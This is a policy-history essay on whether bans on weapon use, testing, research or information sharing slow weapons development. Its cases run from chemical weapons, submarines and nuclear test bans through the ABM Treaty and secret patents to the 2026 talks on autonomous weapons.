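Submarines fit the pattern least well. Their success depends heavily on the enemy, so combat would teach their designers a lot, but most of the lessons would come too late to change the boats fighting that war. Crews could still use those lessons to change their tactics within weeks. American and Soviet submarines also had a substitute for combat that few other forces have, since they spent much of the Cold War secretly following each other. Neither side fired, but each practised against its real opponent, which was trying hard to avoid detection.

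## What happened to development when use was restricted

Cases where governments restricted a weapon's use give more direct evidence of what a ban does than comparisons between weapons that have been used in combat and weapons that have not. What each case shows depends on how mature the weapon was, whether research continued, and what else could explain a slowdown.

### Gas before and after the Geneva Protocol

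In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* reports that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Under terms quoted in *Persistent Fire*, the ban applied only to wars between its parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the fighting.

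In April 1915 the German army released gas from cylinders on the Western Front. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) describes this as the first large-scale gas attack. It killed 1,100 unprotected soldiers and drove others from their trenches, but the Germans had no doctrine for following up the attack and were slow to exploit the gap.

The front hardly moved over the next three years, which gave the Allies time to respond. They issued improvised masks, then better ones, and built their own gas forces. Each side introduced new gases and new ways of delivering them, and the other side revised its masks and drills. The argument about combat use predicts such quick changes in countermeasures and doctrine. But governments had also put their chemical industries to work on gas, so combat feedback does not fully explain these changes.

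The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936) argues that opposition to gas before the First World War had discouraged even experiments and had achieved nothing except to delay defences. The article urges Americans to prepare for gas warfare, so it is not neutral. Still, the Allies did face the first attack without masks, and a ban plausibly makes armies neglect protection against a weapon they do not expect to meet.

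The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted the use of gas, by then a mature weapon, but not its development. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which gave them a reason to keep working on gas. Zanders reports that the League of Nations' military advisers wanted governments to authorise research so that they could protect their forces against illegal use. Price and Tannenwald write that an earlier ban, negotiated in Washington in 1922, won acceptance partly because delegates saw that it would not prevent preparations for gas warfare. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

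Research on chemical weapons continued between the wars. *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare*, a blog history by Trefz, describes mostly technical programmes that worked on production, delivery and protective clothing. They were short of money, which is largely why European armies built up few stocks.

The protocol did not bind the United States because the Senate blocked ratification. Yet the American military obtained no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937, according to the encyclopedia article *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. The article mentions a popular belief that gas was immoral, military doubts about its value, and presidents who chose to follow the protocol anyway. The popular belief and the presidents' choices suggest that a ban can influence a country that has not joined it, but the military's doubts could have had the same result without any ban.

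In the 1930s German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, the most important invention in chemical weapons since the First World War. They were doing commercial research, which a ban on use could not prevent. According to Zanders, the French delegate René Viviani had warned the League in 1920 that governments could not prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder to do for gas than for guns. The discovery is strong evidence that restricting use does little to slow invention.

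### Why the armies of 1939 did not plan around gas

Germany never used a nerve agent on the battlefield (War History Online, *Why Wasn’t Poison Gas Used In WWII?*). According to Legro (2000), *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, many of the newest German agents were not available in deliverable form when the war began. Germany then paid less attention to gas because its conventional attacks were succeeding and it was running short of raw materials. Its armed forces also feared retaliation.

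The German and British armies had other reasons to neglect gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, traces these to their beliefs about how to fight. German generals wanted fast, deep attacks with many decisions left to local commanders, but gas required bulky supplies and central control. British officers had disliked gas since the First World War, when it brought civilian chemists into the army's affairs and gave special privileges to the companies that handled it. Between the wars, the British Army left gas to its Director of Artillery, whose officers seemed more concerned with their horses than with technical equipment.

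Both armies saw some use for gas. In July 1939, British reviewers expected chemical troops to do more in a future war than they had in the last one, and after tests that December, staff officers called gas "a potential weapon of great value". But when the British Chiefs of Staff considered using gas in 1944, they did not want to give up bomber space for it, arguing that explosive and incendiary bombs were well tried and known to be effective.

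Non-use can therefore slow a weapon's development by making commanders less likely to choose it. By 1944 the RAF had dropped explosive bombs on Germany for four years, but it had no comparable record for gas bombs. Commanders had a reason to prefer the explosive bombs they knew, so gas bombs never acquired a record. This effect is separate from the original argument, which is about what designers learn.

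Restraint also discouraged people from using the available information. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 gas bombs for possible retaliation in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers. The Allies at first covered up the accident, and censors let doctors describe the injuries only in general terms. States can normally learn from other countries' wars, and in 1942 Britain received reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The army preferred to ignore them for a political reason, fearing that retaliation would lead to gas attacks on India. In 1944 the Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence.

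### Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s

Iraq began research on chemical weapons in the 1960s. NTI, which works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, says Iraq's early efforts were full of failures and reorganisations. Iraq violated the Geneva Protocol during its war with Iran. By its own count, it used about 100,000 chemical bombs, shells and rockets between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *We Attacked Them with Chemical Weapons*. The Iraqi army relied on them first in defence, and later integrated them into its offensives.

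This large change in doctrine occurred while the army was using the weapon. It involved almost no invention, since by the end of the 1930s chemists in other countries had discovered all the gases Iraq declared. But the war brought urgency and foreign help as well as use. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* describes barely concealed material, logistical and intelligence support for Iraq from the United States, the Soviet Union, Western Europe and the Gulf states.

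Iran also had an urgent reason to develop chemical weapons, and the protocol left it free to develop and stockpile them. It later declared production plants but no munitions. The Trench points out that even if some Iraqi reports of Iranian gas attacks are true, a few munitions would not have enabled Iran to wage chemical war, which also requires an army to make the weapon part of its doctrine. Iran's experience fits the idea that doctrine comes from use, but it is weak evidence because Iran was diplomatically isolated and the public record of its programme is incomplete. In 2011, for example, undeclared gas shells in crates with Farsi markings turned up in Libya.

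| Period | Use of gas | Progress that stands out | What lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1918 | Heavy, by both sides | Performance, doctrine and countermeasures | Doctrine at first |
| 1919–1939 | Rare in Europe, but Italy used it in Ethiopia | Invention, performance and protective equipment | Doctrine |
| 1939–1945, in Europe | Almost none | Preparations to retaliate | Doctrine |
| 1983–1988, in Iraq | Heavy | Doctrine | Invention |

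Reliability is hard to judge in the two middle periods because an unused stockpile provides little evidence of how often its shells would have worked.

### Blinding lasers

The lasers that governments restricted in 1995 were much less developed than gas had been in 1925. Human Rights Watch cited estimates that the United States had spent over $400 million researching and testing tactical lasers without fully fielding one. In May 1995 it publicly identified ten such American programmes. China was further along in one respect, since a state company exhibited a laser at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring and advertised that it could injure eyesight.

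The American government at first opposed a ban. On 31 August it approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, as Human Rights Watch (1995) reported. Around the same time, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the armed services from developing lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. About a month later, while diplomats in Vienna were still negotiating the protocol, the Pentagon cancelled the laser. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that the Army had spent $23 million on it and planned to spend $17 million more.

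A Pentagon spokesman explained that the weapon was of little value, and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. If so, the Army lost almost nothing because of the ban. But the Army must have known how heavy the backpack was when it ordered the prototypes a few weeks earlier, so political pressure explains the timing better. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* describes the campaign by Human Rights Watch, and a Pentagon policy review that followed the dispatch of three experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995.

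The cancellation is poor evidence for the effect of a use restriction. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* did not exist yet, and it bans only use and transfer. Perry's policy went further by restricting development. The lasers had also seen hardly any combat, so their designers lost money and official approval but almost no combat feedback.

The American infantry did not get a blinding weapon with a place in its units, training and plans, but related work continued. The protocol does not cover blinding that is incidental to a laser's legitimate military use, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide weapons. The American Stingray laser also survived, though Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reports that the Army used it only to detect enemy optical equipment and no longer as a countermeasure against it. By 1998 the Pentagon had cancelled several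 blinding-laser programmes, according to Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), but was still working on lasers meant to dazzle people temporarily. Human Rights Watch called the difference between dazzling and blinding lasers "disconcertingly unclear" and warned that soldiers could use one as the other. If that is right, much of the technical knowledge behind a forbidden weapon can survive in a permitted one.

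### Submarines and merchant ships

The interwar rules on submarines restricted how a mature weapon could be used. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count unless land or another ship was near enough to make them safe, according to the text in *Submarine and Place of Safety*. In practice the submarine had to surface and stop the ship, which exposed the submarine to aircraft and warships. In 1935 the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Germany had informed Britain it would accept the rules whatever other countries did (Hansard, 1935). Germany formally agreed to them in 1936.

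Navies could still build submarines and use them against warships. France, Italy and Japan opposed abolishing submarines at the Washington Conference, and the American delegation's advisers also wanted to keep them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*. The Naval Submarine League describes a surge in submarine building after the conference. Engineers could therefore improve hulls, engines and torpedoes for use against warships, and those improvements would also be useful in forbidden attacks.

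The rules did not prevent Germany from developing the forbidden doctrine either. Legro describes how Dönitz, the U-boat commander, revived the First World War plan of attacking trade and trained crews to be aggressive. The crews received instructions on how to follow the rules only on the eve of war. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat sank the British liner Athenia and killed 112 people, despite Hitler's strict orders to follow the rules. By October, German submarines were largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction.

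British measures also weakened the rules. The Nuremberg judgment on Dönitz, reproduced on the history website PHDN, notes that merchant ships reported submarine positions to the navy. It adds that on 1 October the Admiralty announced it had told merchant ships to ram U-boats if possible. This made it more dangerous for a U-boat captain to surface and give a warning. The tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, though it treated the sinking of neutral ships differently.

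Britain had accepted the same rules as Germany but had a very different doctrine. The Royal Navy saw battleships as decisive and did not train its submariners to attack trade. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft then drove the submarine off. Bremen was carrying troops, so Salmon could legally have sunk it without warning. The two navies' prewar beliefs explain this difference better than the treaty, which was the same for both.

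Germany had also been under a much wider restriction, the Treaty of Versailles, which forbade it to have any submarines. The writer Sanger argues that 15 years without them held back German design, since the first new boats were nearly identical to a successful type from the First World War. That may be partly right, but copying a proven design is also the quickest way to rebuild a fleet. The ban evidently set doctrine back less, because officers remembered and revived it. With gas, by contrast, research continued while doctrine stagnated.

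### The landmine convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its parties to use anti-personnel mines that their victims set off, and also to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them. These mines were simple and fully mature weapons, so there was little invention left to slow. The American Society of International Law counted 164 parties in 2025, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had never joined.

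Five parties on or near Russia's border have since moved to leave the convention. They had joined between 2003 and 2012 and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025). In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in a statement that called for "flexibility and freedom of choice to potentially use new weapons systems", quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December, and *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that Finland and Poland would follow early in 2026. In *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Human Rights Watch condemned the withdrawals for putting civilians at unnecessary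 risk.

Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland almost as soon as it left the mine ban treaty, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania and Finland to start domestic landmine production for themselves and Ukraine* describes plans to supply Ukraine too. The short timetable suggests that neither government thought it had lost much knowledge, though the plans don't prove that they could produce mines that quickly. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so armies could keep practising with minefields and watch how both sides used mines in Ukraine. The treaty took away stocks and production lines, which a country can rebuild fairly quickly when the weapon is simple. Production of a complicated weapon might take much longer to restore, because it depends on skills that people lose when they stop using them.

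### Do bans slow weapons, or do states ban slow weapons?

States are more willing to ban weapons they do not value. If they would have neglected those weapons anyway, slow development may be a cause of the ban rather than an effect. This selection problem can make a useless ban look effective.

Suppose that armies value 50 weapons highly and another 50 very little. Over ten years, 80 per cent of the valued weapons improve greatly, and 20 per cent of the others do. Governments ban 5 of the valued weapons and 35 of the others, and the bans have no effect.

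| Group | Weapons | Greatly improved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned (5 valued, 35 not) | 40 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 27.5% |
| Not banned (45 valued, 15 not) | 60 | 36 + 3 = 39 | 65% |

The banned weapons improve less than half as often, even though the bans had no effect. To measure a ban's effect, one would have to compare banned and unbanned weapons that armies valued equally.

Several of these cases show signs of selection. The delegates of 1899 and 1922 accepted bans on gas that they considered unimportant, and the Pentagon described its cancelled laser as having little value. States can also favour a rule because it would hurt their rivals more than themselves. In 1927 the British director of naval intelligence, quoted by the Naval Submarine League, observed that Britain had more to fear from submarines than any other power did. *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a post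 on the historian's blog ACOUP, questions the familiar story that advanced armies gave up gas because they had become too moral.

Price and Tannenwald reject the view that states ban only useless weapons. They note that military staffs have often judged gas useful. In the Pacific, for example, the United States did not use it against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, although Price and Tannenwald think it would have been very effective there and see no threat of retaliation in kind. They accept that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in 1939, but argue that this was because legal and moral opposition had prevented gas from becoming a standard weapon.

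A ban can have this effect without stopping any research. If a government will use a weapon only in retaliation, its planners cannot rely on it to open a campaign. Commanders then have little reason to spend training time on it, and ambitious officers little reason to specialise in it. Military leaders may also discourage people from advocating its use. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command, drafted an article recommending gas attacks on Germany, and the Chiefs of Staff made him delete the recommendation.

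This is compatible with Legro's explanation that officers disliked gas because it did not suit their way of fighting. A rule against using gas gave those officers another reason to spend their money elsewhere. Such a rule can do little when a service wants the weapon. Dönitz and his U-boat officers believed in attacking trade, so they preserved the doctrine through both a ban on possession and a ban on use.

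The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that restricting use slows invention. German chemists discovered nerve agents, navies improved their submarines, and laser research continued in permitted forms. Britain's voluntary restraint with Window did not stop research either. Restrictions probably do affect doctrine and integration, but only when the armed forces are already lukewarm about the weapon. Lost combat feedback explains less of this effect than the original argument assumes. European armies between the wars had little gas warfare to learn from, regardless of the law, and blinding lasers had barely reached the field. In both cases the restriction worked mainly by making the weapon harder to justify.

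Zanders argues that the Geneva Protocol made gas and germ weapons less legitimate and so prepared the way for the conventions of 1972 and 1993, which also banned their development. On this view, a restriction on use may make it easier for governments to restrict research later, even if it does little to slow research in its first decades.

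## Restrictions on testing, research and information

Combat is only one source of information about a weapon, so governments that wanted to slow a weapon's development could try to restrict the others. They could agree to ban tests, ban some kinds of research, or stop people from passing on what they know. How well such a restriction works depends on how much useful information it removes and how easily governments can check that everyone is obeying it.

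### Two thousand nuclear explosions

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet designers still made warheads so light and powerful that one missile could carry several. They learned mainly from test explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of an American group that supports the test ban, puts the number of these explosions at more than 2,000, over half of them American. If tests can replace combat this well, banning the use of nuclear weapons would do little to slow warhead design, but banning tests might slow it a lot.

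Governments restricted nuclear testing in three steps:

| Treaty | What it bans | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground explosions of any size |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb | Smaller underground tests |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Computer simulations, and experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction |

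Weapons designers lost little information under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because its parties continued testing underground and France and China did not join. Designers in the countries that complied could no longer observe how nuclear explosions high above the earth disturb radar and radio, which underground tests cannot fully reproduce. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty affected only the most powerful warheads, and designers could still test those at reduced power and calculate how they would perform at full power.

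A limit on size is also hard to check. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, from the magnitude of the shock it sends through the ground, m. In simplified form,

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

where a depends on the local rock. Suppose that a is 4.05 at one country's test site and 4.45 at another's, where the rock carries shocks better. A legal 150-kiloton explosion at the second site has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who used the first site's value of a would calculate a yield of about 510 kilotons and report a flagrant violation.

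American analysts overestimated Soviet yields for years, partly for this reason. *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of Arms Control Wonk articles, describes how arguments over whether the Soviets were cheating kept the US Senate from ratifying the 1974 treaty. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. The 1996 treaty avoids this problem because analysts only have to show that a nuclear explosion took place, not estimate its size.

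### What designers lost when testing stopped

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. Its weapons laboratories still received billions of dollars a year and used much of the money to replace the information that tests had provided. They built supercomputers to simulate explosions, and lasers to study matter at extreme temperatures and pressures. In underground experiments, they used chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also regularly took warheads apart to look for signs of ageing.

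For some questions these methods were better than a test. In 2006 the laboratories concluded from measurements of old plutonium that the cores of most American warheads would last at least 85 years. A test explosion would have shown only that one warhead of a particular age still worked.

The substitutes for testing have been less useful for new designs. Every warhead in the American arsenal still relies on a nuclear design that the country tested before 1992, and Congress stopped funding a replacement that the laboratories had hoped to certify without a test. The laboratories had plenty of money and talented staff throughout, and they maintained old designs very well but introduced no radically new ones. This is one of the better cases for separating the effect of information from that of funding. However, the end of the Cold War also reduced demand for new warheads, so the lack of testing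 is not the only explanation.

A restriction on testing can preserve the lead of whichever country tested most before it began. Scientists check their simulations against records of past explosions, so the simulations are most reliable for designs similar to those already tested. For a very different design, scientists have to extrapolate. A country with a long record of tests can therefore learn more from its computers than one with a short record. The United States has over 1,000 tests to draw on, while China has declared 45. The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

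A ban on nuclear tests also doesn't stop a country from greatly expanding its arsenal. China roughly tripled its stock of warheads in about four years without openly testing any. A ban doesn't prevent a country from building a simple first bomb either. South Africa built six bombs without a nuclear test.

### Testing policy in late 2026

The 1996 treaty has never entered into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until nine others do too. These include the United States and China, which signed but never ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three say they observe voluntary moratoriums on test explosions.

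In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that officials' later statements did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

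In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive. Short-notice inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could help settle such a dispute, but they will be available only once the treaty is in force.

The American government is trying to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada for this purpose (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the experiment imitated a kind of muffled nuclear explosion that China is alleged to be conducting in secret. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*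 (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was also pressing China to agree that each country could visit the other's nuclear sites.

Russia's foreign ministry complained in September that American statements about preparing for nuclear tests threatened the moratorium (RIA Novosti, *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, said that Russia intended to keep its moratorium but would respond in kind if the United States or another country tested (quoted in Kashevarova, *Ульянов*, 2026, Russian state media). By then none of the three countries had openly resumed test explosions.

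Even if a country cheats on a test ban, the ban may still keep it from getting most of the information that matters. Monitors can detect larger explosions more easily, so a secret test has to be very small, and designers usually learn less from a very small explosion about how a full-sized warhead would perform.

### Where research ends and development begins

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted development, the stage before testing. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only small defences against long-range missiles, at two sites each and later at one. It also banned them from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Without the ban on development, one country might have developed such a system and then deployed it faster than the other could respond.

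The negotiators had to decide when development begins. Satellites can photograph a prototype on a test range, but not a calculation or a laser indoors. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that, because neither country could verify indoor work, they understood the ban to apply once a component moved from the laboratory to field testing. Earlier research remained unrestricted. American negotiators proposed this reading, and the Soviet side accepted it implicitly, without a formal definition.

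Other rules made cheating easier to detect. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its work from them. The two countries could test the permitted land-based systems only at agreed ranges. The treaty also limited where they could put large radars, which take years to build. American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

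In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence of the whole country against missiles. Much of his Strategic Defense Initiative would have operated in space, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned even the development of such defences. In 1985 the administration reinterpreted the treaty. It argued that the ban covered only the technologies of 1972, such as interceptor missiles and radars, so the United States could develop and test lasers and other new devices in space as long as it did not deploy them.

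*ABM TREATY INTERPRETATION*, a legal argument from May 1987, defends this reading by pointing to an agreed statement attached to the treaty, which dealt separately with systems based on "other physical principles". It argues that the statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty's main text already covered future technologies. But the statement has a purpose on the narrow reading too. The treaty allowed a country to develop a laser defence at a fixed site on land, and the statement prevented it from deploying the laser without the other side's agreement. The treaty also defined a missile defence by its purpose and listed the parts it was "currently" made of, which implies that the list could change. The narrow reading is therefore better, and Congress enforced it by refusing to fund tests that went beyond it.

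The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, an argument for the broad reading, reports that laboratory work had gone much faster than expected, but argues that the narrow reading prevented realistic tests and so kept scientists from building on this progress. This is some evidence that the restriction left research free but blocked the information that comes from field testing.

However, the foundation wanted to end the restriction, which gave it a reason to blame the restriction for delays. The technology was also extremely difficult and expensive. The United States left the treaty in 2002 but still had no interceptors in space two decades later. The treaty probably slowed realistic testing, but without it the United States might have learned sooner that the system was impractical.

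### Bans on missile flights

A missile flight is even easier to observe than most field tests, because satellites can detect the heat of the engines and radars can follow the path. In the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to flight-test no more than one new type of land-based intercontinental missile each. In the 1990s some American scientists proposed banning all ballistic missile flights.

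A ban on missile flight tests is partly meant to make governments trust their missiles less. A missile may sit in a silo for decades while its parts age. Engineers can check its electronics and fire its engine on a stand, but they cannot reproduce a whole flight on the ground. Supporters argue that the resulting doubt makes war less likely, because a surprise attack requires more confidence in the missiles than retaliation does.

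Suppose a country aims 100 missiles at 100 enemy silos, one at each. If 90 per cent of the missiles work, about 10 silos survive. If only 60 per cent work, about 40 survive, leaving the enemy four times as many missiles to strike back with. A country that wants only to deter an attack can accept more doubt about whether its missiles work, because even in the second case it would have 60 that do.

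A government might respond to the doubt by building more missiles. If each missile has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, two missiles aimed at the same silo will both fail 16 per cent of the time (0.4²), so only 16 in every 100 silos survive. But if every missile has the same hidden fault, as the Mark 14 torpedoes did, the second is likely to fail along with the first. Extra missiles therefore do not remove the doubt, although a nervous government might still buy them.

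Flight-test bans have two further weaknesses. A rocket that launches satellites uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile, so a country could learn about missiles from its space programme. Other countries may also detect a test without being able to stop it. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea stop launching ballistic missiles, but in 2017 the country flew its first intercontinental ones, which foreign radars detected.

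### A ban on development without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of germ weapons, so in principle it denies developers more information than a testing restriction would. But it has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, partly within an organisation that presented itself as civilian.

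Western governments came to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. They learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

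The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a ban on development can fail to slow a determined government when nobody can inspect its laboratories. The ban may even have given the Soviet Union an advantage, if other countries gave up research that it continued. Inspectors can sometimes check indoor work, as they do in factories under the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, but they need access that governments and companies are often unwilling to give.

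### Secret patents

A government can also allow research but stop people from sharing the results. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, calculates that the orders affected about one in 25 patent applications. Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *Crisis Innovation* that the share at the height of the war was over half, and sometimes 90 per cent, in fields such as radar and cryptography. Until officials lifted an order, the inventor could not receive a patent or disclose the invention without permission.

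To see whether secrecy slowed later inventors, Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret ones. A direct comparison with ordinary patents would be misleading, because officials had chosen inventions of unusual importance, which later inventors would probably have cited more anyway. Fortunately for the study, officials cancelled almost all the orders at once in November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore have been secret for about five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then looked at how the gap changed over the war. In simplified form,

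effect of shorter secrecy = (S₁₉₄₅ − O₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − O₁₉₄₀)

where S is the share of secret patents that a later patent cited, and O is the same share for ordinary patents. Suppose that O is 60 per cent in both years, while S is 56 per cent for 1940 and 68 per cent for 1945. The effect is (68 − 60) − (56 − 60), or 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 1940 gap removes the advantage of being an important invention, provided that officials applied the same standard throughout the war. Gross found little sign that the standard changed.

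The results depended on who owned the patent. Among owners without a contract from the government's wartime research office, OSRD, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The difference came largely from citations in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have prevented a round of follow-up inventions without causing inventors to forget the original ideas.

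Gross also checked whether the orders kept information from the public. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new technical words until 1945, when their use jumped. Almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were as likely to appear as other chemical terms.

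This is good evidence that blocking information slows later invention, but the orders also delayed an inventor's right to profit from a patent, and firms that received many orders tended to leave the affected fields. Long secrecy reduced citations by other inventors but not by the patent's owner, who already knew about the invention, which suggests that information mattered too. The study also misses early follow-up work, because American patents did not list citations until 1947.

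Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on OSRD contractors, which may be the most important result for weapons. These contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. A government can therefore keep the people in its own weapons programme well informed while secrecy slows everyone else.

### Could governments restrict combat data?

Treaties have restricted military information before. According to NTI, the parties to the ABM Treaty promised not to give other countries technical descriptions or blueprints of the systems it banned. An equivalent rule for combat data might require an export licence to sell or share labelled drone footage, like the licences many countries already require for weapon parts.

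Such a control would be difficult to enforce, because data take up little space. At five terabytes a day, a year of Ukraine's drone video would fit on roughly 90 disks of 20 terabytes each, which one person could carry in a car. The labelled frames are more useful for training and take up far less space. If each is a megabyte, all 5 million would fill a quarter of one disk.

Data is easier to control on a platform it cannot leave, like Ukraine's, because the owner can record who used which videos. But a model trained on the videos contains much of their useful information, so a restriction meant to slow development would have to cover models too. Ukraine, however, built its platform to speed up its partners' work.

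Gross's finding about contractors also suggests that export controls might slow a company that is based in a country at peace and has no other source of combat footage. They would do little to slow Ukraine or Russia, which collect their own footage and share it with their developers.

### Is research too well hidden to restrict?

Diplomats have good reason to prefer bans on use to bans on research. A gas attack leaves victims, and foreign governments can often find out about it. Research usually takes place indoors and may have civilian as well as military purposes. A ban on all research that might contribute to a weapon would hamper medicine and industry, and a dishonest government could still break it in secret.

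This is a strong objection to restricting research, but tests and data transfers lie between research and use. The table compares the options only roughly, because each row covers many weapons.

| What governments restrict | Information this removes | How well others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Potentially the most, since every later stage depends on it | Poorly, unless inspectors have access |
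| Transfers of combat data | Little for the country that collected the data, more for others | Poorly, except on a platform that records access |
| Field tests of missile defences | Evidence that the parts work together outside the laboratory | Fairly well, by satellite |
| Missile flights | Most evidence of accuracy and reliability | Very well, though space rockets complicate matters |
| Nuclear explosions | Much of what designers need for a radically new warhead | Well, except for very small explosions |
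| Use in war | Much for drones, almost nothing for nuclear warheads | Usually well, though governments may deny an attack |

The reply is convincing for nuclear explosions and missile flights, where the most informative tests are also hard to hide. It is much weaker for data transfers, which are almost as easy to hide as research.

Tests of small weapons are also hard to identify by satellite. A drone company can learn from hundreds of short flights over a private field, and these would look much like flights by a farmer or a hobbyist. Small drones probably gain more from frequent trials than any other weapon, so a testing restriction would be hardest to check for the weapons that engineers can improve fastest.

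## What the argument implies for autonomous weapons

Many autonomous weapons are small drones, so a restriction on testing them would be hard to check. Diplomats have instead mostly discussed rules for how armed forces may use these weapons, so it matters whether such rules would also slow development.

### The talks in December 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which governments added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.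 The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. In those two years, a manufacturer that revises its drones every six weeks would produce 17 versions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the conference's outcome.

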